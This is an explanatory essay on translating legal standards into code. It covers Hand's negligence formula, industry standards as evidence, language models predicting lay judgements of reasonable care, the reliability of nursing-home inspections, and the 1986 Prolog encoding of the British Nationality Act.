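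Hand went through a century of decisions on absent bargees and found no general rule. He explained why by listing three variables: the probability that the barge will break away (*P*), the injury that will result if she does (*L*) and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). The owner is liable if *B* is less than *P* times *L*:

```
INPUTS  B, P, L

IF    B < P × L
THEN  leaving out the precaution is negligent
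ELSE  leaving out the precaution is not negligent
```

Suppose keeping a bargee aboard costs $500 a day, and an unattended barge that breaks loose will cause a $400,000 loss.

| Probability of breaking loose that day | Expected loss (*P* × *L*) | Burden (*B*) | Leaving the barge unattended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | $400 | $500 | Not negligent |
| 0.002 | $800 | $500 | Negligent |

An owner who leaves the barge empty is negligent if the probability of barges breaking loose on a given day is above 0.00125, or one day in 800. The owner is therefore careful if barges break loose one day in 1,000, but negligent if they do so one day in 500.

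Hand put no figures into his formula. He noted that the danger is greater in a storm or a crowded harbour, but that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". He left open whether a bargee had to stay aboard at night, which he said local custom might settle. He held only that this owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, because it was wartime, the January days were short and crews were constantly moving barges in a hurry. The owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking. Despite the algebra, Hand's method here is closer to Cardozo's than to Holmes's, since he looked at the circumstances of one pier and declined to announce a rule for all piers.

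### Why the formula is not an algorithm

Given values for *P*, *L* and *B*, a computer can apply the formula by multiplying *P* by *L* and comparing the result with *B*. But the law does not specify those values, and people who agree on everything that happened in the harbour can still disagree about them.

The probability depends on which other days count as similar. A lawyer for the owner might include every barge moored in New York that year, while the other side might include only crowded piers in January. The narrower the comparison, the less evidence there is. Suppose records cover 1,000 similar days and show one barge adrift. The chance of seeing exactly one is 37% if the true probability is 0.001, and 27% if it is 0.002. These records are only slightly better evidence for the lower figure, even though the outcome of the case depends on which figure is right. A better instrument can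 correct a faulty radar reading of a car's speed, but none can measure how likely the *Anna C* was to break loose on one particular afternoon.

The other two inputs involve judgements of value. Flour and barges have market prices, but a sailor's life does not. The burden includes a bargee's wages and lost freedom to go ashore. In *Conway v. O'Brien* (1940), which concerned a Vermont statute on negligence worse than the ordinary kind, the same court, the Second Circuit, had called a similar problem "essentially self-contradictory" because it meant measuring incommensurable factors by a quantitative standard.

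Hand's definitions also need some correction before anyone can program them. He defined *P* as the chance that the barge would break away, but he did not think a bargee could have prevented that, because the deckhand and the harbourmaster would have ignored any protest. A bargee could only have noticed the leak and called for help. A program should therefore compare the burden with the expected loss that the precaution would have prevented. Hand's result reflected this, since the owner recovered in full for the collision and lost money only on the sinking.

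The same correction matters at a railway crossing. Getting out of a truck takes little effort, and staying in it might get the driver killed, so a hasty use of the formula would require him to get out, as Holmes's rule did. But if, as Cardozo thought possible, getting out doesn't make a collision any less likely, it has no value as a precaution, however large the loss.

Someone also has to choose which precautions to test, because the formula does not supply them. In a lawsuit, the lawyers do this. The owner could have kept a bargee aboard by day, by day and night, or only in storms, or could have paid for stronger lines. Each precaution has its own burden and prevents a different part of the loss.

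A program could ask the jury for all three numbers and do the arithmetic. The jury would still make the decision, as the law requires, but the decision might not be more exact. With a burden of $500 and a loss of $400,000, jurors could reach the verdict they wanted by entering a probability of 0.0013 for negligent or 0.0012 for not negligent, and few people have intuitions precise enough to tell those apart. Hand offered the algebra only to bring the idea "into relief", and it does that well, explaining why more care is needed in a storm and why an expensive precaution against a tiny risk may be unnecessary.

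### What a technical standard proves

Written technical standards look like a better source of numbers. Engineers call an agreed specification, such as a safety code for ladders, a "standard", and many of these are precise enough to count as rules in the legal sense. A programmer might conclude that a product or company that meets the relevant code has satisfied the duty of reasonable care.

American courts generally do not decide whether someone took reasonable care by industry standards alone. In *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, Hurwitz and Lu (2026) examined 107 cases that discussed industry standards and found that complying with a standard almost never settled a claim, while failing to comply was rarely enough by itself to establish liability. In negligence suits, courts treated standards as evidence of what reasonable care required: which risks people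 knew about, which precautions were feasible and what competent people in the field usually did.

Hand had taken the same approach to custom in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Tugboats without radio receivers had missed a storm warning, and carrying a receiver was not yet customary. Hand held the owners negligent anyway, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Common practice can show that a precaution is feasible, but a company can be negligent even when it follows the common practice of its industry.

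Under a doctrine called negligence per se, breaking a statute can establish that someone was careless if the legislature meant the statute to protect people like the victim from the kind of harm that occurred. Courts have applied the doctrine to laws requiring lights at night. In *Saunders v. Consumers Energy* (2022), the court treated an industry code and the company's own standards only as evidence, but a breach of a government permit supported a finding of negligence per se.

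Even a statutory requirement is usually a minimum, so someone who obeys it may still be negligent if the situation called for more. Occasionally, someone can break a statute without being negligent. In *Tedla v. Ellman* (1939), New York's highest court excused people who had broken a traffic statute, because obeying it would have put them in more danger. Cardozo had a similar objection to getting out of the truck. Legislators can make compliance a complete defence, but courts seldom assume they have done so unless the statute is clear.

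Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to treat AI standards, including those for automated vehicles, in the same way. These standards may be weaker evidence than older ones, because committees are writing them before engineers have learned much from accidents. Article 40 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a system meeting certain official standards meets the Act's requirements. That presumption concerns compliance with the Act, so a court hearing an injury claim could still find that the developer should have done more.

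The survey is better evidence of how lawyers use standards than of how often each use succeeds. Its cases come from several jurisdictions with different doctrines, and Hurwitz and Lu did not regard them as a comprehensive dataset. They also used ChatGPT to look for patterns in their case summaries and to draft the analysis, which they then revised. But their main finding matches *The T.J. Hooper* and decades of later doctrine, so it doesn't depend much on the sample.

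A technical standard is useful to a programmer as long as the program reports only whether the standard was met. Software can measure the gap between a ladder's rungs and report that it meets the standard. It should not report that the manufacturer took reasonable care, because meeting the standard is evidence of reasonable care but does not settle the question.

### Predicting what people find reasonable

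A program could try to predict what ordinary people would call reasonable care, instead of calculating it or reading it from a code. Psychologists and lawyers have begun to study how people make these judgements. Kevin Tobia argued in 2018 that people consider both what others commonly do and what they ought to do.

In a 2021 study, Christopher Brett Jaeger gave people four short stories about accidents in which someone had failed to take a precaution. He varied whether the precaution was common or uncommon, and whether it was cheap or expensive. Participants decided whether the person had been negligent and rated their confidence, and he combined the answers into a 21-point score. The score was an average of 5 points higher when the precaution was common. The cost of the precaution had no statistically significant effect. Cost is the *B* in Hand's formula, so the participants do not seem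 to have been applying the formula.

In *The Silicon Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) repeated the experiment with twelve language models. He had each model play 117 invented people, whose ages, incomes, politics and other characteristics matched the American population. One was a 61-year-old Hispanic woman with a high school education who leaned Democrat. Each invented person judged four stories, giving 5,616 responses, 5,595 of them usable. The models answered in their own words, and another model converted the answers into scores.

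Like Jaeger's participants, the models tended to judge people more harshly for leaving out a common precaution, although the difference was not statistically significant for some models. Cost again had no significant effect. The closest model's score rose by only 2.6 points when the precaution was common, about half the human figure. Having the models play invented people improved their match with the human results by about 7% on average, but the best single result came from a model that was not playing anyone, whose score rose by 4.6 points.

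Arbel was struck that the models followed ordinary people's priorities rather than the cost-benefit reasoning of legal textbooks. The result for common practice supports him. The result for cost is weaker evidence, because a model whose answers did not depend on the stories at all would also show no effect of cost. Jaeger's article was several years old by then, so some models' training data may have included his findings.

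The models were less consistent on another test, taken from Roseanna Sommers's research on consent. A man buys something only to earn reward points, and plans to give the item away. In one version, the shop assistant lies about what the item is, and in the other, about whether it earns points. People think the lie about points matters more to him, yet they also think he consented more fully in that version. Six of the nine models Arbel tested judged instead that he consented more fully when the lie was about the item. These models are several generations old, and newer ones may do better.

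A model that perfectly predicted ordinary people's views would still not encode reasonable care faithfully. Jaeger's participants were more lenient when few people took the precaution, so a model that copied them would tend to excuse the tugboat owners in *The T.J. Hooper*, whom the court held negligent. Juries do use their own sense of what is reasonable to apply the law, but a judge can instruct them that custom is not decisive, and they hear evidence and deliberate before reaching a verdict. An average of people's separate answers to a short story omits the instruction, evidence and deliberation. It also gives an answer in cases like Pokora's, which the law leaves to the jury hearing the case.

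Prediction is more useful when the legal question is about what people think. In *Leonard v. Pepsico* (1999), a man tried to claim a fighter jet that a television advertisement had offered for 7,000,000 Pepsi points. The judge ruled that no reasonable person would have taken the offer seriously, but she had no survey of the teenagers Pepsi was targeting. How those teenagers understood the advertisement is a question of fact, and a model's estimate could be evidence of it, much like a survey.

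Arbel recommends that judges use models in this way to check their intuitions, not to decide cases. He also wants courts to disclose the model, the prompt and any invented people they used, so that the parties can challenge the result by trying a different model or rewording the prompt.

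## Nursing home inspection: are precise rules applied more consistently?

Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, compared nursing home inspections in the United States and Australia and concluded that inspectors can apply broad standards more consistently than precise rules. Australian inspectors enforced 31 broad standards, one of which required a "homelike environment", and they agreed with one another more often than American inspectors did. The Americans enforced more than 500 detailed federal rules, and most checked over 1,000 once state rules were included.

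John and Valerie Braithwaite, of the Australian National University, had not expected this. Critics called the Australian standards "motherhood statements", and the Braithwaites at first agreed. They used to tell American regulators that Australia still had to write proper guidelines.

They distinguished consistency, which they called reliability, from validity. Inspections are consistent if different inspectors give the same home the same result, and valid if the result is true. A 12-inch ruler that is really 13 inches long is consistent but not valid, because it gives the same wrong measurement every time.

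### Measuring agreement

In 50 Australian homes, a senior nurse working for the researchers visited at the same time as the government's team of two or three inspectors. The researchers barred the two sides from discussing the standards during the visit. Each side then rated the home on every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required". They gave the same rating for a homelike environment in 88% of homes, and in 94% after comparing notes. When the researchers added up each home's ratings, the totals had a reliability coefficient of 0.93, where 1 is perfect.

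The two sides agreed about failures as readily as about passes, and on 12 of the 31 standards, fewer than half of the homes passed. This matters because high agreement means little if almost every home passes. Two inspectors who each passed 90% of homes at random would both pass 81% of them.

The American evidence came from three earlier studies. In each, two teams inspected the same homes, and researchers compared the breaches they recorded.

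| American study | Homes | Time between the two inspections | Share of recorded breaches that both teams found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, 1982 | 20 | About a month | 8% |
| New York and Massachusetts, 1985 | 13 | None | 58% |
| Tennessee, 1987 | 21 | One day | About 9% |

The Tennessee figure is calculated from two other results. The second team repeated 25% of the first team's findings but recorded twice as many breaches overall. If the first team recorded 100 breaches and the second 200, both teams recorded 25 of the 275 distinct breaches. The delay between visits does not explain the poor results in Wisconsin and Tennessee. If homes had corrected their faults after the first visit, the second team should have found fewer, but it found more.

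These percentages are not comparable with the Australian 88%, because they leave out every rule that both teams thought the home had obeyed. Suppose two teams check 500 rules and record ten breaches each, four of them the same. Together they record 16 different breaches and agree on 4 of them, or 25%, but they give the same answer on 488 of the 500 rules, or about 98%.

The Australian figures can be converted to the American measure. Homes in the study failed 13 of the 31 standards on average. If the two sides agreed on about 88% of all the standards, they differed on about four. Two lists of 13 failures that differ on four standards share 11 of the 15 failures that appear on either list, or 73%. That is higher than any of the American results, though not by much for New York and Massachusetts. A short list of standards also makes chance agreement more likely. Two teams that each failed a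 home on 13 of 31 standards at random would share about a quarter of their combined failures, compared with almost none for two teams that each picked ten rules out of 500.

The Braithwaites considered a similar objection, that an inspector with 500 rules simply has more ways to record a problem under the wrong one. They replied that this does not help a home that has been treated inconsistently, and that it is a reason to have fewer rules.

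### The reliability paradox

The American rules multiplied because almost everyone wanted tighter wording. The industry complained of inconsistency when a home failed a broad standard that a similar home had passed. Consumer groups thought vague standards were unenforceable. Legislators, lawyers and scientists also wanted more precision, for their own reasons. Regulators split one standard into two, and later split each of those again. Each split could make one part of the law clearer, but together they produced more rules than any inspection team could check.

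Two inspection teams can disagree widely even when every rule is perfectly precise, if neither has time to check them all. Suppose each team checks 100 of 500 rules, chosen at random, and never makes a mistake. Each has a one-in-five chance of checking any rule that the home has broken. On average, both teams will find the same 4% of the breaches and at least one team will find 36%, so only one in nine of the breaches recorded will be recorded by both.

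Real inspectors had reasons for choosing which rules to check, but those reasons varied from team to team. One inspector said that inspectors in her state used about 10% of the state's rules repeatedly and never used most of the others. A nursing home administrator said that teams found pharmacy problems when they included a pharmacist and nursing problems when they included a nurse. One team passed a home on every dietary rule because the home's dietary problems looked too serious to investigate in the time available. Two weeks later, a dietitian inspected the home and failed it on many of them.

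Inspectors also tended to decide that something was wrong before they looked for a rule to record it under. They might record one breach, several or none, depending on how hard they searched and how hard they thought the home was trying. The team leader then ticked "met" for the remaining rules, usually without reading them. Legislators had added rules to limit inspectors' discretion, but the longer list gave inspectors more rules to choose from.

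Australian teams could discuss all 31 standards one at a time. They listed the evidence for and against each, went back for anything missing and explained their ratings to the home's managers. They also relied on residents' opinions. Inspectors who may never agree on what counts as good food can still agree on whether the residents like it. This is close to Waddington's advice to decide whose opinion determines what is "reasonable".

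Precise rules caused another kind of inconsistency when following them didn't serve their purpose. A Chicago inspector found a man and a woman in adjoining rooms that shared a toilet, which the regulations forbade. Neither could use the toilet, and moving either of them would have been upsetting. He ignored the breach but warned the managers that a colleague might record it. Like the judge who releases Fuller's sleeping passenger, he made an exception based on the rule's purpose, and the home could not know whether the next inspector would do the same.

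### What the comparison leaves open

The Braithwaites acknowledged that their conclusion might be wrong, because every study was small and had design flaws. Their own study covered only two states, and they suspected that inspectors from different states would agree much less. They trusted the figures more when combined with what they had seen at 103 inspections in the two countries.

A bigger difficulty is that the American rules were both more precise and more numerous. Nobody tested a short list of precise rules or a list of 500 vague ones. The calculation above works whatever the rules' wording, and some of the evidence also suggests that number matters more than precision. In Wisconsin, for example, pairs of professionals who judged homes on just 11 criteria achieved a reliability coefficient of 0.78, although government inspectors in the same state agreed on very little. (Experiments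 that give judges the same case under either a rule or a standard are better at isolating the effect of wording.)

Training probably helped as well. By the time of the study, 93% of Australian directors of nursing, who ran the homes, had taken a course on the standards. When 410 of them rated their own homes, they agreed with the inspectors 92% of the time. People can apply a vague word consistently if they have learned to use it in the same way, but people who haven't might apply it less consistently.

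Australian inspectors may also have agreed partly because their checks were not very thorough. One standard required homes to help residents keep control of their money. Inspectors asked the person in charge of the accounts how the system worked, looked at some documents and asked residents and visitors about problems. Two teams that did this would usually agree. If one team audited every account, it might discover fraud that the other missed, so its rating would be more valid but the two teams would agree less often. American inspectors watched nurses give out medicines and often found error rates of 10% or more. The Braithwaites wrote that Australian visits "reliably fail to uncover such problems".

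### What happened next in Australia

The Australian system soon got worse. Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite (2007) report in *Regulating Aged Care* that the system's founders had planned to interpret the standards more strictly as homes improved. But by 1994 officials were treating the standards as a minimum and taking pride in the rising number of homes that passed. After a change of government, an accreditation agency took over inspections and assessed homes on 44 expected outcomes. More than 99% of its assessments found compliance.

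The agency aimed to have 94% of homes in compliance at any time. Some inspectors told the researchers that supervisors changed findings of non-compliance without explanation. In one home, three inspectors privately agreed that the care was poor, then reported nothing negative to the managers. Meanwhile, newspapers exposed horrific neglect. Two inspectors who always write "compliant" agree perfectly, so this system could have scored very well for consistency while giving residents almost no useful information about the quality of care.

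Braithwaite and colleagues called the regulator "captured" by the industry, though they thought it had also encouraged some real improvements. The regulator's failures show that the consistency the Braithwaites had measured depended on inspectors being free to report what they saw. They do not show that broad standards cannot work, because supervisors who want good results can also overrule findings made under precise rules.

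In the latest accreditation round covered by the 2007 book, about one home in nine failed at least one outcome. AOQ's *2021 Royal Commission Report Systemic Issues for Aged Care Quality Professionals* (2021) puts the figure for residential services in 2018–19 at one in five. Either care had become worse or inspectors had become stricter, but the failure rate alone cannot show which.

A royal commission, a formal public inquiry, published its final report on 1 March 2021 (Parliamentary Library, 2021). The commission blamed substandard care partly on providers and partly on "fundamental systemic flaws" in the design and governance of the aged care system (quoted in COTA, *Final Report of Royal Commission into Aged Care Quality and Safety*). It also called for an urgent review of the standards. In September 2025 the Inspector-General of Aged Care judged that the reforms so far fell short of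 what the commission had envisaged (*Summary of the 2025 Progress Report on the Implementation of the Recommendations*, 2025).

New standards took effect on 1 November 2025. The regulator, the Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission, calls them "more detailed and measurable" in its *Strengthened Aged Care Quality Standards*. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Strengthened Aged Care Quality Standards* (2025) divides the seven standards into 36 legally binding outcomes and about 150 actions that providers can take to achieve them. Some actions are precise. A home should have a registered nurse on duty at all times, and a dietitian should review its menus at least once a year. Others are as broad as any of the 1987 standards, such as keeping the environment "safe, welcoming and comfortable". Auditors rate providers on the outcomes, so their list is still much closer in length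 to the old 31 standards than to the American 500.

### Inspection by program

A program can check 500 rules as easily as 31, without omitting any by mistake or skipping the dietary rules because time is short. If both teams in the earlier calculation had a program that checked all 500 rules against the same accurate records, they would find the same breaches. Code therefore removes one cause of the paradox, but only for rules whose facts are already in the records. For example, a program can find gaps in a nurses' rota or calculate that a dietitian's last review was 14 months ago.

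For everything else, the program relies on answers that a person enters. If it displays 500 questions, the inspector still has too many to answer properly. When American inspectors began using long, fixed interviews with residents in 1990, they often ran out of time or the resident grew tired, so they asked the early questions properly and fudged or ignored the later ones. A program would process the fudged answers in the same way as the proper ones.

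The answers also vary in quality. American regulators use quality indicators calculated from nurses' assessments of residents. *Inter-rater reliability of nursing home quality indicators in the U.S* compared the results from homes' own nurses with those from research nurses. They matched 98.1% of the time on whether a resident was tube-fed, but only 65.3% of the time on whether a resident had little or no activity. Much of the agreement on activity would have happened by chance, because few residents were in that category. The study's measure of agreement beyond chance, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, was 0.83 for tube feeding and 0.23 for activity, a gap that calculating the indicators by computer does not close.

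Relying on records alone would create a different problem, because the home writes most of them. The Braithwaites warned that if inspectors counted how many residents attended activities, managers would wheel in sleeping residents to raise the number. In a New York trial, one inspector followed instructions and judged a pressure sore from the patient's chart. Another watched the sore being treated and saw that it was getting worse. The evaluators treated the second inspector's extra work as a departure from the protocol. A program that read only charts would always follow the protocol, but it would also repeat any errors in the charts.

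A program could still help inspectors apply a word like "homelike". The definitions of the three Australian ratings in the 1995 study can be written like this:

```
IF       any resident suffers abuse, neglect, a denial of
         rights or other significant detriment
THEN     rating = urgent action required

ELSE IF  residents experience what the standard describes
THEN     rating = met

ELSE IF  most residents fully experience it
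OR       all residents substantially experience it, and the
         home is dealing with the remaining minor concerns
THEN     rating = action required

ELSE     rating = ?
```

People have to supply every condition, but the program makes sure that they consider each one in the same order. Writing it out also shows that none of the three definitions clearly covers a home that most residents find bleak and institutional but where none of them is suffering significant detriment. Inspectors probably chose "action required" for such homes without further thought. A programmer who typed "action required" into the last line would be making the same sensible guess for every such home in the country, and the department that wrote the definitions might never learn that they were incomplete.

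## The British Nationality Act as a computer program

A programmer who translates a whole statute into code keeps finding gaps like that one, often where no word is vague. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes how a group at Imperial College London encoded most of the British Nationality Act 1981, which defines who is a British citizen. Routen and Bench-Capon wrote in *Hierarchical formalizations* (1991) that this project had perhaps done the most to popularize encoding legislation.

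The group chose the Act partly because it was controversial and created several new classes of citizenship. It was also largely self-contained, and it had come into force only on 1 January 1983, so there was no case law to encode. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in July and August 1983 without expert legal help. By December the group had about 150 rules running on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory. They estimated that the complete Act would need about 500 rules.

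### From section 1(1) to a question on the screen

Section 1(1) makes some people citizens at birth. As an if-then rule, it looks like this:

```
IF    the person was born in the UK
AND   the date of birth is 1 January 1983 or later
AND   on that date, the person's father or mother was
      a British citizen or settled in the UK
THEN  the person is a British citizen under section 1(1)
```

The group wrote their rules in Prolog, a language that works backwards from conclusions to conditions. To find out whether someone is a citizen, the program looks for a rule with that conclusion and tries to establish each of its conditions. Many of these conditions have rules of their own. Section 50 of the Act defines "settled", for example, so the program replaces the word with the conditions in the definition. To establish that a parent was a citizen, it goes through the citizenship rules again for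 the parent. Eventually it reaches conditions that the Act does not define. It can look some of these up in stored data or calculate them, and it asks the user about the rest.

In the group's example, a user asks whether a baby called Peter was a citizen on 16 January 1984. The program asks when and where Peter was born (3 May 1983, in the UK) and who his father is. His father, William, was born in 1952, too early to be a citizen under section 1(1), so the program checks section 11, which covers people who were citizens of the United Kingdom and Colonies with a right of abode in the UK just before the Act came into force. The user answers yes to both and confirms that Peter has not lost his citizenship. The program reports that Peter is a citizen under section 1(1). The user can type "why" to see which rule prompted a question and "how" to see the reasoning behind the conclusion.

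The question about William's right of abode is only one line on the screen, but answering it requires knowledge of the Immigration Act 1971. The group suggested that a human expert or a second program encoding the 1971 Act could supply the answer.

Sadri could not translate the Act one section at a time, because later sections kept requiring changes to the rules for earlier ones. Section 1(3) lets some people register as citizens if they are not already citizens under section 1(1) or 1(2), so the program had to record how and when each person became a citizen. Under section 50(9), a man was legally the father only of his legitimate children, and section 47 allowed children to become legitimate when their parents married. Whether a man was legally a child's father could therefore depend on the date, so every rule that mentioned a parent had to change.

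### "If he is of good character"

The group expected trouble from three conditions that the Act leaves undefined: "good character", "reasonable excuse" and "sufficient knowledge of English". Baby Peter's claim involves none of them, but an adult who applies for naturalisation must be of good character and know enough English.

The group dealt with vague conditions by assuming that each one is satisfied and attaching the assumption to the answer. Their example is "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character", where Peter is presumably an adult. The program can treat the requirements of a reasonable excuse or sufficient knowledge of English the same way.

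The conditional answer matches the law fairly well where the law settles a case. An applicant who fails some other requirement gets a plain "no" without anyone judging his character, while one who meets all the others learns that only his character remains to be judged. The program gives a war criminal the same conditional answer as a nurse with no convictions, but little is lost because the Act leaves both decisions to the Home Secretary.

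The example sentence is wrong for a different reason. The High Court explained in *CBW & Ors, R (on the application of) v Secretary Of State* (2026) that the Home Secretary must be satisfied that an applicant for naturalisation is of good character. Even an applicant of good character is not a citizen until the Home Secretary grants the application. A more accurate answer would be "The Home Secretary may naturalise Peter, if satisfied that he is of good character", which also makes clear whose opinion counts, as Waddington recommends. The group already had a way to write this, which they used where the Act allows the Home Secretary to extend a twelve-month time limit to six years in special circumstances. They added a separate rule that applies only if the Home Secretary decides that it should.

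The conditional answer works well where the law calls for someone's judgement, because it leaves the question of character open. But if the program asks about character and the user types "yes", it confirms without any condition that Peter is a citizen. Bench-Capon and Visser, in *Open Texture and Ontologies in Legal Information Systems*, point out that such programs treat "showed good cause" for a late claim in exactly the same way as "aged over 65". COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)*, an assessment by a research project on computational law, objects that only courts and tribunals can authoritatively settle what such concepts mean. The program can therefore safely show a conditional answer to anybody, but a yes-or-no question is faithful to the law only if it is answered by someone entitled to decide the matter.

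The programmer must also take care when applying the device to exceptions. Suppose a law takes citizenship away from anyone guilty of "serious disloyalty". If the program assumed this vague condition was satisfied, it would treat everyone as disloyal. It should instead answer that Peter is a citizen unless he has been seriously disloyal.

### The baby whose parents nobody knows

Section 1(2) treats a newborn baby found abandoned in the UK as having been born there to a parent who was a citizen or settled, "unless the contrary is shown". The difficulty for the program came from "unless" and "shown" rather than from the slight vagueness of "newborn".

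Prolog treats a statement as false if it cannot prove it, a method called negation as failure. This works well for most exceptions. Section 11, for example, sets out a general rule and then excludes some people from it. If the program cannot show that William is one of them, it assumes he is not. The method is safe as long as the program contains every way the statement could be true.

For an abandoned baby, it leads to the wrong answer:

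1. The program tries to prove that one of the baby's parents was a citizen or settled. Nobody knows who they are, so it fails.
2. It concludes that neither parent was a citizen or settled.
3. It treats this conclusion as showing "the contrary".
4. It refuses to recognise the baby as a citizen.

Section 1(2) exists for babies like this one, but the program reaches the opposite result because it treats what is unknown as false. Ordinary logic would not help either. It takes "it is not the case that no parent qualified" to mean that a parent did qualify, so someone would have to prove what the Act presumes.

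The group solved the problem by spelling out what it would take to show the contrary about the parents:

```
IF    someone has identified the baby's father
AND   someone has identified the baby's mother
AND   neither was a British citizen or settled in the UK
      when the baby was born
THEN  the contrary has been shown
```

If either parent is unknown, the presumption stands and the baby is a citizen. The third condition was still awkward because the Act offers so many routes to citizenship that the group could not write out every way of failing to be a citizen, so they had the program ask the user instead. Waddington's spreadsheets avoid the original mistake with a separate value for "unanswered".

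If the parents turned up years later and it emerged that neither had been a citizen or settled when the child was born, the program would withdraw its earlier conclusion. The group found nothing in the Act about this situation and thought the drafters had not anticipated it. The Act does not specify whether a ten-year-old would lose citizenship from the day of the discovery or count as never having had it.

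The program also needed the date on which each person became a citizen, which the Act does not state for section 1(1) or 1(2). For babies covered by section 1(1), the group used the date of birth. Section 1(2) treats a foundling as if section 1(1) applied, which suggests using the date of birth again, but that date may be unknown. The group therefore used the date on which the baby was found, so the program did not count a foundling as a citizen between birth and discovery.

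They called this a reasonable approximation and noted that it would be easy to change. The approximation would rarely matter in practice. But if the Act makes foundlings citizens from birth, the program gives the wrong date, and if the Act leaves the date open, the program gives a date that a programmer chose. A user who saw the date on the screen would have no reason to suspect either problem.

Some provisions depend on events that never happened, such as one covering a person who would have become a citizen but for having died. The group wrote one set of rules for people who were alive on the relevant date and another for people who had died before it. To do this, they had to work out all the conditions that the drafter had avoided listing by using the "would have" wording, which was harder than representing those conditions in Prolog.

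Finding such gaps can be useful before a law is passed. The group thought drafters could use an encoding to test a bill, and Home Office officials who had helped draft the Act made a similar suggestion when they saw the program in January 1984. Some governments now share this hope.

### Leith's attack

Philip Leith attacked the whole approach in *Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming* (1986). In *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, Leith (2010) recalled that the article was so strident that the journal distanced itself from it. He had written much of it because his doctoral examiners, one of whom was keen on Prolog, thought he had dismissed logic programming too quickly.

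Leith's main objection was that law cannot simply be copied out as a set of rules, because judges interpret legislation in a social context that he thought an if-then clause leaves out. He believed that many lawyers thought otherwise because they had learned a simplistic view of law from Hart. This seems unfair to Hart, who insisted that deduction cannot decide cases in the penumbra.

He also argued that the group misunderstood logic, because philosophers dispute whether the logician's "if ... then" means the same as the ordinary one. As an example, he quoted a clause for section 1(1), but this was the group's first approximation, which they replaced a few pages later. He also accused them of using counterfactuals, which he equated with plain if-then statements. The group used "counterfactual" for provisions like the one about people who had died, and listed these provisions among their unsolved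 difficulties.

A related but stronger objection is that the program's conclusion that somebody is *not* a citizen is reliable only if the program contains every route to citizenship. Section 1(1) makes people citizens "if" they meet its conditions, and other sections provide other routes. But the program treats whatever it cannot prove as false, so in effect somebody is a citizen "only if" one of its rules makes them one.

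The group had already conceded much of what Leith said about legal reasoning in their 1986 paper. They wrote that they had not tackled the "much more difficult problem of simulating legal reasoning", only the mechanical application of rules to individual cases. They had picked an Act that suited this aim, had tested the program on a limited number of people and never meant to turn it into a working service. Routen and Bench-Capon later added that they knew of nobody who thought legal reasoning was only deduction. They also warned that the Act had special features that made the program work unusually well. Bench-Capon had helped to encode the law on supplementary benefit, a very different kind of legislation, and the two concluded that the method would generally give only a first approximation to a practical system.

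Leith's criticisms of the wider movement were better supported. He quoted a claim from within it that formal logic is the only suitable language for representing information, and he quoted Robert Kowalski, one of the Imperial College group, who acknowledged in 2001 that logic programming had not fulfilled some of its most ambitious promises. Leith thought that legal expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's advice, had mostly gone unused and were little better than checklists. But a reliable checklist would have been useful for the Nationality Act, because few people could work out unaided that William's status depends on section 11 and a statute from 1971.

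### Programs for doubtful words

Other researchers wanted programs to do more with a doubtful word than leave the user to interpret it. Bench-Capon and Visser surveyed these attempts as work on "open texture", a term they used broadly for any condition that the courts have to settle.

The Imperial College group suggested adding rules of thumb drawn from decided cases. If tribunals had repeatedly accepted illness as a reasonable excuse, for example, the program could accept it too and give a conditional answer for any other excuse. The group left these rules out of their own program and warned that they might not cover every case.

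Uri Schild's programs in effect gave each doubtful term two lists, one of conditions that show the term applies and one of conditions that show it does not. If a case meets no condition on either list, the program gives no answer. The two-list version of the park rule works this way. A case can also meet conditions on both lists, as when an applicant was ill but had also ignored three reminders. The program can then present both arguments to the user or apply a general principle, such as preferring the more specific rule.

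Anne Gardner, who worked on offer and acceptance in contract law, distinguished easy cases from hard ones. Builders of practical systems adopted the distinction and let their programs decide only the easy cases. Bench-Capon and Visser objected that much of legal reasoning consists of resolving hard cases, and that it is difficult to tell which cases are easy. For example, a program that looks only for doubtful words would classify Fuller's memorial truck as an easy case.

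Kevin Ashley's HYPO, described most fully in 1990, reasoned from precedents instead of rules. It dealt with trade secrets, where a company's claim gets weaker as more people learn the secret. If a company once won although ten outsiders knew its secret, a new claimant whose secret has reached only five can argue that its case is stronger on this point. If the secret has reached fifteen, the opponent can distinguish the precedent. HYPO compared cases on several such scales and ranked the precedents by how well they matched, without reducing the match to a single number.

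Statistical programs, including early neural networks, learned a formula from past cases and used it to give one answer for a new case, sometimes with a level of confidence. Like the app for predicting Montana juries, they could only forecast a decision. Schild's lists and HYPO's precedents are easier to use faithfully, because an official can read the arguments in them and still make the choice.

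### How "good character" hardened

For good character, the rules of thumb came from the Home Office. The Home Office's *Good character requirement (accessible)* (2026), the guidance for its caseworkers, acknowledges that the Act does not define the term. It then lists conduct for which caseworkers will "normally" refuse an application. Many of the entries depend on an amount or a date, and some of them have changed:

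| Applicant's history | Older applications | Newer applications | Date of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-month prison sentence | Normally refuse, unless it ended at least 15 years ago | Normally refuse, however long ago | 31 July 2023 |
| Six-month prison sentence | Normally refuse, unless it ended at least 10 years ago | Weigh all the evidence about the person's character | 31 July 2023 |
| Illegal entry 20 years ago | Not normally a reason to refuse | Normally refuse | 10 February 2025 |

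The second row shows that the guidance has not become stricter or more precise in every respect. Other parts remain vague. Caseworkers should consider refusing people who are "notorious", which the guidance illustrates with Henry VIII and his treatment of two of his wives. The guidance also suggests that four minor offences in ten years might not make someone a persistent offender, but that three in six months might.

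The rule on illegal entry was the most contentious change. Previously, caseworkers normally refused someone for entering illegally only if it had happened in the preceding ten years, and they could disregard it altogether for many people who had since settled. If a refugee who arrived hidden in a lorry in 2005 applied for citizenship on 9 February 2025, her journey would not normally have counted against her, but if she applied a day later, caseworkers would normally refuse her. The new rule changed the outcome without Parliament altering the words "good character", although the update history of the Home Office's *Good character* (2025) describes it as a clarification.

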